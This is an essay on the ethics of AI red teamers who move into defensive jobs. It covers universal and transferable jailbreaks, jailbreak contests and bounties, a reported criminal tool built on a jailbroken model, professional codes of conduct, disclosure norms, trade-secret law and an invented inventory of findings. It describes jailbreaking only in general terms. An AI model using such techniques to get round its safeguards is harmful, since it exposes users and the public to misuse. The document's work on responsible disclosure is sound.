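# Moving from attacking AI systems to defending them: the ethics of disclosure, confidentiality and conduct

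## Researchers who move from attacking AI systems to defending them

People who look for ways to make AI systems misbehave often go on to work for the organisations that have to prevent it. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hire them, as do security firms, independent testing organisations and government institutes, because someone who has broken many systems has a fair idea of where the next one will break. But the move raises ethical questions that an ordinary change of job does not. The researcher may know of flaws that nobody has fixed, may have promised a former client never to discuss them, and may be about to work for that client's competitor.

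Many of these flaws are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that bypass its safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that developers add so that the model refuses, say, to help with a weapon. Some jailbreaks work on only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to a criminal and more worrying to developers. The term "exploit" comes from ordinary computer security and means code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack.

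Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses for the people who must protect it. The name goes back at least to the 1960s, when the US military had a "red team" play the Soviet Union. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined the AI version as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", but the definition doesn't specify what should happen to the findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no standard for reporting the results. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found were public for only three of the six. So knowing that somebody "did red teaming" for a company tells you very little about what they may now disclose.

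Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to the people who can fix it, then to the public after it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing specified information, sometimes indefinitely.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Common software vulnerabilities tend to come from a specific, isolated mistake, such as failing to check what users type into a form or setting access permissions wrongly, and a small change to the code often fixes them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these with the failures of AI models, which people do not predict and whose causes are hard to trace even afterwards.

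The attacker also doesn't need to touch the code. Joey Melo, a professional attacker of AI models, told SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* that he tries to make a system do what he wants without changing its rules, much as he used to play with the settings of the video game Counter-Strike. Much of the work is conversation, and a feel for language can matter as much as programming. Code is useful too. Feffer and colleagues found that some red teams consist of language models that generate the attacks.

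A fix may be only partial. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known remedy. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so that a classifier misreads it. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade and made little progress. The difference from software is one of degree, though, and Sinha and colleagues give two examples of older flaws that also lack a full fix. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors with no general patch. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks the particular exploits it knows about and makes others harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues want the same for AI, with each unpatchable weakness treated as a class and each working attack as a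 separate vulnerability within it.

A researcher changing jobs may not be able to tell whether a developer has fixed a weakness, because the developer can block the exact prompt in a report and leave the underlying weakness in place. Partial fixes still help. Melo told SecurityWeek that jailbreaking had become far more difficult over the previous two years, though he expects that no system that keeps changing will ever be completely safe from it.

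A jailbreak may also work on models from developers who have never heard of it. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that transferred directly to the most advanced commercial systems. This is called a transferable flaw. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but that component usually has a maintainer who can issue one repair for everybody. With a transferable jailbreak, somebody has to tell each developer, and each developer has to find its own defence.

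The last difference is probably the most awkward one. Someone who reads a description of a software bug often still has to write the exploit, but a jailbreak prompt usually is the exploit, so anyone who knows it can use it. Finding one can take enormous effort. In March 2025, the AI security company Pangea ran a contest in which players had to trick a chatbot into revealing secret phrases. Over 1,000 people submitted more than 329,000 prompts, and only 86 people reached the last room, according to Pangea's *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory*. In Anthropic's public test of a new set of filters in February 2025, 339 researchers logged over 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams earned a combined $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Repeating a successful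 jailbreak may take no more than copying and pasting, though some attacks need a long exchange and a skilled user, and a developer may already have blocked the wording. There are also buyers for what jailbreaks make possible. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's models.

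### Routes into defence

Melo came from penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with the client's permission. It tends to be narrower than red teaming, which covers an organisation's whole security. He had worked at two security companies, Bulletproof and Packetlabs, and taught himself about AI in his spare time. He entered Pangea's contest to keep learning, spent the month on it, won every level, and joined Pangea as a red-team specialist in June 2025. CrowdStrike, a much larger security firm, bought Pangea later that year, and Melo became a principal security researcher there. Someone with this background is used to written permission and a defined scope, and may also remember very well the weaknesses of clients from years of earlier work.

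Valen Tagliabue took a less conventional path, starting red teaming in 2023 with a background in psychology, according to a profile by HackAPrompt, a platform that runs jailbreaking contests. HackAPrompt credits Tagliabue with winning its own first competition and Anthropic's challenge, although four teams shared the money in Anthropic's challenge. Tagliabue now does red teaming for AI laboratories full time. The profile is an advertisement that appears under an invitation to start a career in the field, so it is better evidence that the route exists than that many people can follow it. Having no single employer complicates an independent tester's loyalties, because the laboratories compete and someone who works for several of them may know things about each that the others would like to know.

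Academics who move to defending AI systems tend to have fewer secrets to keep, because they have already published much of what they know. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University published attacks on language models in 2023 and then founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems. For researchers like them, the difficult decisions often come earlier, when they decide what to publish.

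Ordinary computer security went through all this a generation ago. Its best-known case is the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a group of hackers from Boston. In May 1998 seven of them testified before a US Senate committee under names such as Mudge, Weld Pond and Space Rogue. The U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-609*, the printed record of the hearing, records the chairman, Fred Thompson, asking whether the seven could make the Internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. Mudge confirmed it and added that one of them could do it alone. They all had day jobs and paid for their own equipment. Weld Pond was then working on a program that cracked Microsoft Windows NT passwords. Some years later he was a consultant at @stake, the security company that absorbed the L0pht in 2000, and InfoconDB's *The L0pht Testimony, 20 Years Later* lists Microsoft among the customers he advised. Under his own name, Chris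 Wysopal, he later co-founded the security company Veracode. Mudge, whose name is Peiter Zatko, managed research programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and returned as its chief information officer in 2024, according to DARPA's *Peiter Mudge Zatko*. Vendors changed too. In the late 1990s they often sued or threatened to sue people who reported flaws, but by the time of Duo's *Time and the L0pht March On* (2018), companies large and small were running bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under stated rules. Wysopal thought this change had taken about ten years. BBC's *Exposing the hidden history of computer hacking* puts the recovery of hackers' public image at about 15 years.

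The precedent is encouraging, but it consists of a few famous people for whom things went well. SecurityWeek claims that very few hackers who go legitimate ever go back, which may well be true, but it gives no figures.

### Who has a claim on the researcher

Users of an AI system, and anyone else its misuse could hurt, have the most at stake when it has an unfixed flaw, and they usually know the least about it. They never agreed to bear the risk. They need the person who found the flaw to tell someone who can act on it and to keep the details from people who would exploit them.

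Earlier clients and vendors have a claim to the researcher's confidentiality because the researcher promised it. A developer may have let the researcher test a model before its release in return for a signed NDA, or a contest organiser may have permitted attacks under rules that kept the results private. Such a promise can outlast the job by years, and the former client has usually relied on it.

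The new employer can expect competent work, loyalty within reason, and candour about anything that might interfere with either, but not other companies' secrets. A sensible employer would not want those secrets, since receiving them can lead to a legal dispute with a competitor.

A researcher's duty to keep a former client's secrets rarely conflicts with her duties to a new employer and its users, but it can. In one hypothetical case, a freelance tester under an NDA with no end date finds a universal jailbreak in a developer's model. The developer blocks the prompt she reported and tells her that a proper repair will take months. Before then, she joins a rival's safety team, and in her second week she sees strong signs that the rival's model has the same weakness. Finding such weaknesses is her job, but the NDA covers everything she knows about this one. Telling her manager would break the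 NDA, while keeping quiet would leave users at risk and mean doing her job badly. Even running the old prompt to check would use confidential information, and pretending to discover the weakness afresh would deceive both companies.

The first developer could resolve most of this problem by giving the tester permission to speak, and she has good reason to ask. But it may refuse or not answer. Mudge told the senators that companies often left a flaw unfixed until the L0pht publicized it. That pressure worked because the companies could generally write a patch once they had to. But the tester has signed away the right to publish, and if no full repair exists, publishing would help attackers at least as quickly as it pushed the developers to act.

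The timing of her case is plausible. Sinha and colleagues expect that flaws without a patch may need longer periods of secrecy and coordination among more parties. The longer a flaw stays open, the more likely someone who knows about it is to change jobs.

These questions are more pressing because most defenders still attack AI systems for a living. IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) reports that after Pangea hired Melo, he spent his days attacking AI models, studying the outputs and working out how criminals might abuse them. If developers cannot predict how a model will fail, somebody has to provoke the failures, and do so again after each repair. Sinha and colleagues compare the psychological harm of this work with that of content moderation.

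The move therefore changes researchers' duties more than their daily work. The same prompt to the same model may be a hobby, a breach of the developer's terms or a paid assignment, depending on who authorised it and who receives the result. Melo told SecurityWeek that virtue lies in being able to cause harm and choosing not to. That is a sound personal standard, but a former client or new employer cannot check whether a researcher meets it. It is more useful for them to ask who authorised a given test and who received the findings.

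## What professional codes of conduct ask of them

Security professionals had codes of conduct long before people began jailbreaking chatbots, and five of these codes are relevant to a researcher who moves into defence. The broadest is from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing researchers and practitioners, whose Code of Ethics is addressed to all computing professionals, including students (ACM, 2018). ISC2, which certifies security professionals, has a much shorter code of four "canons". They require members to protect society and its infrastructure, act honestly and legally, give competent service to "principals", and advance the profession. Manning's *ISC2 Code of Ethics* explains that principals are employers and clients. In February 2026 ISC2 added a longer *Code of Professional Conduct*, which gives more detail where the canons are vague.

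The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2019) wrote its code, EthicsfIRST, for the people an organisation calls when somebody has broken into its systems. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) covers the companies CREST accredits, which sell penetration testing and similar services. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the ethics of medical research to research on computers and networks.

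| Code | Authorisation | Confidentiality | Disclosure of flaws | Conflicts of interest | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Use systems only with authorisation, or when the public good compels it | Honour confidentiality and keep commitments | Tell the appropriate parties about problems; whistle-blowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Be open about them | Avoid harm; everyone is a stakeholder in computing |
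| ISC2 (canons and 2026 code) | Use privileged access only for authorised and legal purposes | Protect private, proprietary and regulated data | Report vulnerabilities that put anyone at risk, through the proper channels | Disclose actual and potential conflicts promptly | Protect society and the common good |
| FIRST | Act only on systems one has authority to access | Respect requests for secrecy where possible; if another duty conflicts, tell the information's owner at once | Agree timelines with vendors and others; inform people who can help | No separate duty, but avoid bias | Minimise harm from disclosure; respect human rights |
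| CREST | Document the scope, exclusions and restrictions of each job | Tell no third party without the client's approval, unless law, a regulator or a scheme owner requires it | Report serious issues to the client | Avoid them; declare personal gains | General respect for the rights of everyone affected; the detailed duties concern the client |
| *The Menlo Report* | Obtain informed consent; check the law | Protect people's private information | Be transparent about methods and results, but consider what criminals could do with them | Not among its four principles; accountability comes nearest | Consider everyone the research could harm |

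The codes largely agree on authorisation, except that the ACM Code permits unauthorised access "when compelled by the public good". A researcher who had jailbroken a commercial chatbot against its terms of use might cite this exception, but "compelled" is a strong word, and acting out of curiosity wouldn't qualify.

The codes differ more over third parties. CREST's detailed duties protect the client, who pays for the test. *The Menlo Report*, by Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, does the most to protect third parties. US rules on research ethics protect "human subjects", people whom a researcher interacts with or whose private information the researcher obtains. That definition excludes someone whom a criminal later defrauds with the help of a published jailbreak. The report proposes asking instead whether the research could harm people, whether or not they took part in it. That question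 suits jailbreaks much better, because the people at risk usually have no connection to the researcher.

### Whom the codes bind

ISC2 has the most power to hold individuals to its code. It has more than 265,000 certified members and associates, and a member who knowingly breaks the canons faces a panel of peers and can lose their certificate. Members must also file a complaint when they see another member break the code, and keeping quiet may itself be a breach. Anyone can complain under the first two canons, according to Manning, but ISC2 restricts who can complain that a member served principals poorly.

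CREST acts mainly against companies. It can suspend or expel them, bar their staff from its examinations, sue over a broken NDA, warn third parties and reclaim the cost of its investigation. The code also covers consultants who work for a member company as subcontractors. Member companies must tell CREST within 30 days when a consultant leaves. This rule seems meant mainly to check that the company still has enough qualified staff, since it sets no requirements about what the consultant may take with them.

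The other three have much less force. ACM members agree to follow its Code, as Communications of the ACM noted while the current version was in draft, and ACM describes the Code as "a basis for remediation when violations occur". FIRST lists things that people "should" do, a term it takes from Internet engineering standards, where it means that someone may depart from a rule for a good reason after weighing the consequences. FIRST lists no penalties. *The Menlo Report* recommends no means of enforcement. EPIC (2012), an American privacy group, objected to it for that reason and wanted the Department of Homeland Security to follow federal privacy laws instead of adopting unenforceable principles.

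ACM and FIRST address anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way", and *The Menlo Report* includes independent researchers among its intended readers. ISC2 and CREST can punish people and companies by withdrawing certification or membership, but only those that sought it.

Even a professional body that can expel members may find enforcement difficult. ASIS, a professional association for the security industry, revised its code of ethics in 2023 after a task force reviewed five years of complaints. ASIS's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* explains that the association cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so a real investigation is slow and expensive. Most complaints concerned defamation or business disputes, often between consultants, and the old rules didn't allow ASIS to act on those. ASIS gave up on an enforceable code of ethics and adopted a new code of conduct that lets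 it remove members in certain circumstances. A dispute between two AI developers over what a researcher told her new employer would look a lot like the business disputes in those complaints.

### A request for a rival's jailbreak

Take again the freelance tester who reported a universal jailbreak to one developer under an NDA and then joined a rival's safety team. Suppose her new manager hears about the jailbreak and asks her for it.

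CREST's code would restrict her most. It forbids disclosing a client's information or the results of an assignment to any third party, "formally or informally", so even a casual hint would count. The client can permit disclosure, and a law, a regulator or the owner of a testing scheme can require it, but there is no exception for public safety. The duty would formally fall on a CREST member company that had hired her for the test, so the code wouldn't apply if she worked directly for the developer as a freelancer.

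The ACM Code also supports refusing. It requires her to honour confidentiality and keep commitments, and a summary of the Code on Simon Fraser University's course pages treats the confidentiality principle as a reminder to pay attention to NDAs. She can tell her manager that she has an obligation to a former client, but she shouldn't pretend to know nothing. The manager might cite ACM's provisions on reporting risks, under which it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. But those provisions exist to reduce harm, and a competitor's wish to have the jailbreak isn't evidence of harm. They would support disclosure more strongly if the first developer had left its users exposed for months and refused to let her warn anybody. Even then, ACM warns that misguided reporting can itself cause harm.

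FIRST gives the most practical instruction. When a duty to inform others conflicts with a request for secrecy, the person who holds the information should immediately tell its owner about the conflict. So the tester would write to the first developer before giving her manager anything, and ask for permission to discuss this one flaw. If the rival's model has the same weakness, the rival is also an affected vendor, which FIRST counts as a party to coordinated disclosure. She would need to word the letter carefully, because telling the first developer that the rival's model is vulnerable would reveal her new employer's secret.

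FIRST also advises people whose duties conflict to think through who would be affected, preferably with a colleague, and to choose the course that infringes the fewest of its principles. If outside pressure makes that impossible, they should go ahead, possibly under protest, and record the dilemma. The tester could follow most of this advice. She can describe her problem to a colleague without describing the prompt, and a dated note would help her if either company later accused her of acting in bad faith. But going ahead under protest is harder to accept when she has been told to hand over somebody else's secret.

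*The Menlo Report* would have her start by identifying everyone who stands to gain or lose: the users of both models, the two developers, and the criminals who would like to have the prompt. Giving it to the rival might protect the rival's users sooner, but it would also add another place the prompt could leak from. The NDA falls under respect for the law, although Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues accept that law and the public interest sometimes diverge. This approach is a good way to make sure she has considered everyone affected, but it doesn't tell her what to do.

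ISC2's canons come closer to doing that, because they are ranked. When two canons conflict, the higher one takes priority, according to two guides for people taking ISC2's exams, Infosec Institute's *The ISC2 code of ethics* and one from Dummies. The manager's request appeals to the third canon, on serving principals. Her promise to the first developer falls mostly under the second, on honesty and legality, which outranks the third, so she should refuse. A rule that puts honesty and the law above loyalty to an employer is useful to a new employee facing her manager.

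The order is harder to apply when users are in danger. Protecting society is the first canon, so on a literal reading she could break the NDA whenever that would make people safer. But almost anyone who leaks a secret can claim to be protecting society, and the ranking doesn't show that giving a working jailbreak to a competitor is the right way to do it. She can instead ask the first developer for permission. Colleagues who have never seen the prompt can also test the rival's model as part of their normal work, provided she doesn't steer them towards the answer. If those options failed and the danger was serious, the first canon would give her a real argument for breaking her promise, but only by telling as little as possible to whoever could fix the problem.

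If her manager also holds an ISC2 certificate and keeps pressing her after she has explained the NDA, ISC2's rule on reporting other members may oblige her to file a complaint against him, which few people would do in the first month of a job.

The codes therefore agree on the ordinary case, in which an employer simply wants what a competitor has. They disagree about exceptions. CREST leaves the decision to the client or the law, FIRST wants the owner of the information told first, and ISC2's ranking puts the public above both companies. A similar dilemma suggests that the disagreement is real. Kohno and colleagues (2023) imagined an industry researcher who reviews an anonymous paper and finds in it a severe flaw in her own employer's software. She could warn her employer and protect its users, or respect the confidentiality of peer review. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*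 (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), Kohno's group found that different schools of moral philosophy support different answers to such dilemmas. Lent and colleagues suggest that the researchers who wrote the imaginary paper could have prevented the problem by planning from the start to contact the vendor. Similarly, the tester's decision would have been much easier if her NDA had allowed her to warn other affected developers after a fixed period.

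### How far AI security research follows these norms

Lent and colleagues wanted to know whether people who study attacks on language technology follow the customs of ordinary computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing (NLP), for the word "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They kept the papers whose titles or abstracts showed they were relevant, which left 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

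They then coded each paper by hand. To decide whether it discussed ethics, they looked for an ethics section, read the parts where such a discussion usually appears, and then searched the whole text for "ethic". They looked for mentions of misuse and coordinated disclosure in much the same way, using search words such as "disclose" and "contact" for coordinated disclosure. They also followed links to code and checked that the repositories contained code.

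Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned that somebody might misuse the work. None stated that its authors had told a vendor about a flaw before publication. About 36% came without usable code. Lent and colleagues also count this as a failing, because defenders are short of time and attackers will rebuild an attack anyway.

Lent and colleagues give no overall figure for harm minimisation, partly because the researchers whose papers they studied disagreed about what counted as harm. Some who proposed defences thought their work carried no risk, while others pointed out that attackers could study a defence to get round it. Lent and colleagues do describe good practice. One group testing whether an attack could extract private data planted invented records, so that nobody's real data was at stake. Another did not attack systems that people were using.

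Lent and colleagues found no declared disclosures, but some researchers may have contacted a vendor without mentioning it. Many of the papers attacked old or home-made models, which often had no obvious vendor to tell. Some attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and the lack of a declared disclosure is harder to excuse in those cases. The study also didn't use "jailbreak" as a search term, and it left out preprints, where much of the work on attacks appears. Lent and colleagues name a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues as an example of what they excluded, and they suspect that practice outside peer review is worse. They may be right, but they can't show it from their sample, and one of their own examples of good conduct comes from outside it. Carlini and colleagues (2024) reported a flaw to OpenAI and held back their paper until the company had responded and reduced the risk.

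They advise researchers to plan for possible harm before the study starts. They also advise including languages other than English, since attackers can use a poorly protected language to get round a model's safeguards, and consulting the people who speak those languages. They recommend contacting the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and recording this in the paper. For open-weight models, notifying the provider or the hosting platform may be the best anyone can do. Researchers who hold back their code should explain why and consider whether they should publish the attack at all.

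Sixty to 90 days is a reasonable starting point for someone reporting one flaw to one vendor. It may not be enough for a weakness that requires expensive retraining, and Lent and colleagues acknowledge that such weaknesses exist. They also note that disclosure depends on personal contact, while researchers are under pressure to test more and more models.

### Guidance for AI red teamers

The five codes leave open some questions specific to AI red teaming. For instance, FIRST calls for affected vendors to coordinate, but it may be unclear which vendors a transferable jailbreak affects until someone has tried it on their models. CREST requires testers to report serious issues to the client, but that requirement doesn't settle whether an issue is still open once the client has blocked one wording of the prompt.

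ISC2's 2026 code mentions AI only in a general clause about new technologies, which calls for risk assessment, clear responsibility and security controls before an organisation adopts them. It doesn't cover people who attack AI models for a living. Its provisions on secrecy and conflicts of interest are more useful to someone changing jobs. They cover other companies' proprietary information and even the appearance of a conflict. According to ISC2's *NEW! Code of Professional Conduct*, the code applies to all cybersecurity professionals, certified or not, but it contains no penalties of its own, so for uncertified people it is little more than a recommendation.

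In *From Security to Safety*, a 2025 conference talk, Jeremy Miller of the security training company OffSec argued that testing an AI system for safety involves moral judgement in a way that testing it for security often doesn't. A tester can usually establish whether she got past a password, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful enough to report depends partly on values. Miller thinks penetration testers can handle this if they bring curiosity, compassion and some humility about what they know. That is sensible advice for an individual, but a former client couldn't hold anybody to it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues went further and proposed rules of engagement for outsiders who test AI systems. Neither his advice nor their rules have the standing of ISC2's canons or CREST's code, because nobody loses a certificate or an accreditation for ignoring them.

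### Researchers who belong to no professional body

The codes arguably miss many of the people who matter, because a talented independent can ignore both ISC2 and CREST and still find work. Someone who comes to jailbreaking from psychology, as Valen Tagliabue did, may never have needed a security certificate, so ISC2 may have nothing to revoke. CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2023) is for member companies and consultants who use the CREST name professionally.

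The usual reply is that others can impose a code by contract, even on researchers who belong to no professional body. An employer can write FIRST's duties into an employment agreement and dismiss someone who ignores them. CREST already reaches some freelancers this way, through the member companies that hire them. A conference can refuse papers from authors who don't comply, and a bounty platform can withhold payment, which might influence researchers more than a peer review panel would. Safe harbours, in which a company promises not to sue over research that keeps to its conditions, work the same way.

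The reply is only partly convincing in practice. Lent and colleagues note that major conferences and journals already require authors to follow the ACM Code, yet half of the papers in their sample had no discussion of ethics. A requirement has little effect if nobody checks whether authors follow it. Conferences could easily require a sentence on whether the authors contacted the vendor, and reviewers could see at once if it was missing.

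Contracts have another weakness in the case of the rival's jailbreak, because the employer who would enforce the code is the one asking for the secret. The first developer has no part in that contract. It can rely on its NDA with the tester, but it can't make her new employer apply its own code of conduct. An employer's code is therefore a better safeguard against a dishonest researcher than against a dishonest employer. A researcher who expects this pressure could ask, before she signs, for a clause that lets her refuse any task that would break an earlier promise. If the employer refused, that would help her decide whether to take the job.

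## Sorting what may be taken into the new job

A clause that lets a researcher refuse certain tasks is useful only if she knows what she has already promised. After several years of contests, bounties and short contracts, she may well have forgotten some of those promises. She should list them before the old job ends, while she still has access to the contracts and can ask the other parties to clarify the terms.

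Her promises are the easiest to list because most of them are written down in contracts, bounty terms, contest rules and the emails in which she agreed to an embargo, the period during which a flaw stays secret after she reports it. The artefacts she holds take longer to find. These are materials left over from research, such as prompts, transcripts, exploit code and harmful model outputs, and they end up in easily overlooked places, including saved chatbot conversations, automatic backups and screenshots on a phone. What she knows is the hardest to list, but one line for each flaw she could reproduce from memory is enough.

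The list shouldn't contain any secrets. "Jailbreak reported to developer A in May" identifies an item well enough, and if she included the prompt, she would have to protect the list too. Some items need to be split, because a single transcript might contain her own technique, a client's confidential instructions to its chatbot and a dangerous answer, and she may have to treat each differently.

She can then ask four questions about every item:

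1. Who owns it?
2. What has she promised about it?
3. Who could it harm?
4. Is it already public?

Whether she may use an item in the new job depends mostly on who owns it and what she has promised. How carefully she must store it, and whether somebody needs to know about it soon, depends on the harm it could do. Whether it is already public matters less than people tend to expect. Telling a colleague about a jailbreak that has spread widely on social media reveals nothing new, but confirming that a rumoured one works on a former client's model would reveal something new. An NDA may still cover information that has since leaked.

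Depending on the answers, she can use the item, report it, return it, lock it away or delete it, and some items need two of these. If she can't work out who owns something, she should leave it behind and ask.

### General skill and trade secrets

Ownership is often the hardest question, because a red teamer carries much of what she learned at work in her head. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, gives a fairly clear answer. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The definition excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work, and the directive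 gives employers no ground for limiting the use of skills acquired honestly.

In AI red teaming, this usually means that a general approach belongs to the researcher but a particular result may not. For instance, anybody may act on Lent and colleagues' point about poorly protected languages. But if a tester found that one client's filter fails in a particular language, that finding is probably the client's secret, even if she used only general knowledge to find it. A rough test is whether she could teach what she knows to a class without revealing anything about a client's system. An unusual technique could pass this test and may still be a former employer's secret, if the employer developed it at its own expense and kept it confidential.

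The directive gives independent researchers some help. It treats information as lawfully acquired if someone discovered it independently or learned it by testing a publicly available product, unless a legally valid duty barred them from doing so. An NDA could create such a duty, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's terms of use could.

The US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to take, copy or pass on a trade secret without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. To be guilty, a person must intend to benefit somebody other than the owner, and must know or intend that the owner will be harmed. The offence has no exclusion for skill like the EU's, but US courts have generally treated an employee's general skill and knowledge as her own. An honest mistake is unlikely to meet the intent requirements, though the owner might still sue. A researcher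 who deletes her files could still commit the offence, because it includes communicating a secret, which she can do from memory.

The new employer has legal reasons to be careful too. A recipient commits the US offence only if it knows that the secret was stolen or taken without authorisation, but it may be liable under the EU's civil rules if it ought to have known. A manager who asks a new recruit for a competitor's jailbreak would struggle to argue that he didn't know where it came from.

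The US Code (2018) also gives people immunity from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. According to the law firm Troutman, the immunity was meant to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with the threat of a lawsuit. Contractors and consultants can rely on it too, but PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* warns that it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the material. A court first granted the immunity to a dismissed manager who had kept some of her company's secrets and disclosed them to her attorney, according to Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*.

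The immunity may not cover a researcher who tells a government institute about an unfixed jailbreak purely for safety's sake, because an unfixed jailbreak isn't normally a violation of law. It would be more likely to apply if she suspected the developer of lying to a regulator about the flaw. Its wording also refers to trade secret law, so a developer might still try to sue her for breaking a contract. The EU exception is wider in one respect, because it covers misconduct and wrongdoing as well as illegal activity if the person acts to protect the general public interest. But a slow repair may not count as wrongdoing. She should talk to a lawyer before relying on either rule.

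### An invented inventory

In this invented example, a researcher who has freelanced for three years will join an AI developer's safety team in two weeks. She has seven items on her list.

| Item | Owner | Promise | Who it could harm | Public? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill at testing chatbots | The researcher | None | Few people, if she uses it for defence | Mostly | Use |
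| A jailbreak that works on several developers' models, which she hasn't reported | Probably the researcher | None | Users of all those models, and the public | No | Report; lock away until the developers have it |
| A jailbreak she submitted to a developer's bounty | Unclear, but the developer controls disclosure | NDA with no end date | Users of that model and perhaps of others | No | Lock away; ask for consent to share it |
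| A flaw in open-source software, which she reported 60 days ago | Nobody owns the flaw | 90-day embargo | Everyone who runs the software | Not yet | Lock away for 30 more days, then use |
| Transcripts with dangerous biological content | Unclear | None beyond the service's terms | Potentially a great many people | No | Report the problem, then delete |
| A former client's test report | The client | Confidentiality clause | The client and its customers | No | Return; delete copies |
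| Live test credentials | The former client | Use them only for the test | The client and its customers | No | Ask the client to cancel them, then delete |

She can use her general skills without permission, including her feel for long conversations with a model, her knowledge of published attacks and her ability to write clear reports. If an old NDA seems to forbid even that, a lawyer should review it before she starts, since the employer may have claimed more than the law allows.

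The unreported jailbreak is the most urgent item, and she should deal with it before her first day. Her new contract may give the employer rights over work she does after joining, and the employer might not be keen to warn its competitors. She found the flaw in her own time and has promised nothing about it, so for now she is free to tell every affected developer. She could lose that freedom if she enters the jailbreak in one developer's bounty first, because the NDA might stop her from telling the others. If she wants the bounty, she should first get written permission to warn the other developers. She should tell her future employer at the same time as them. If she held the jailbreak back so that she could impress her employer by reporting it after she starts, users would stay exposed in the meantime.

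She has much less freedom with the jailbreak she has already submitted. Like the tester whose manager wanted a rival's jailbreak, she needs the first developer's permission to share it, even if that developer has paid her and blocked the prompt. She could also ask the developer to warn other developers. She should keep a copy only if the terms let her, and she probably doesn't need one.

The open-source flaw is a simpler case, because the promise has an end date. If her new employer runs the affected software, she still can't tip it off, but she can ask the maintainers whether they would warn the company early too. She should also give them a private email address that will still work after she changes jobs, because embargoes can go wrong when nobody can reach the person who reported the flaw.

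Nobody at the new company needs the biological transcripts. They may show that a jailbreak worked, and a developer might need some of that evidence to repair its model. She should ask the developer how to send it safely, then delete her own copies. For her records, a short note of the date, the model, the general type of request and the result is enough. A developer could later deny that the problem was serious, and she would have less evidence to show, but that matters less than the risk of keeping instructions that might help someone hurt a great many people.

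She has to return or destroy the client's report, whichever the contract requires. Blacking out the client's name usually isn't enough to let her keep it as a template or a sample of her work, because the structure of the system and the list of weaknesses can still identify the client. She can write a new template from scratch.

Only the client can cancel the credentials. Deleting them from her laptop would not stop anyone else who had a copy from using them. She shouldn't log in to check whether they still work, because her permission ended with the test. Having the client confirm that her access is closed will also help her if somebody later breaks into the system.

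### The dispute over bounty NDAs

Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for universal jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of their models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants must sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even one that Anthropic has resolved. The test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models and the names of other participants are also confidential. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

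OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made the model answer all five biological safety questions. Participants signed an NDA covering "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme. Accepted applicants still sign an NDA.

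A participant in Anthropic's programme who later joins a rival may tell her new employer that she took part, which lets her explain why she must stay out of certain work. OpenAI's April terms list no similar exceptions, so a participant in OpenAI's programme should ask before mentioning it.

There is a decent case for these NDAs. Participants in these programmes are trying to extract information about biological threats, so publishing a successful prompt before the flaw is repaired could help someone cause serious harm. The rule about resolved jailbreaks is also defensible. An old prompt could help an attacker find a new one if the repair was only partial, and it might still work on another company's model. Joining is also voluntary, and a legal buyer gives people who find jailbreaks an alternative to selling them to criminals.

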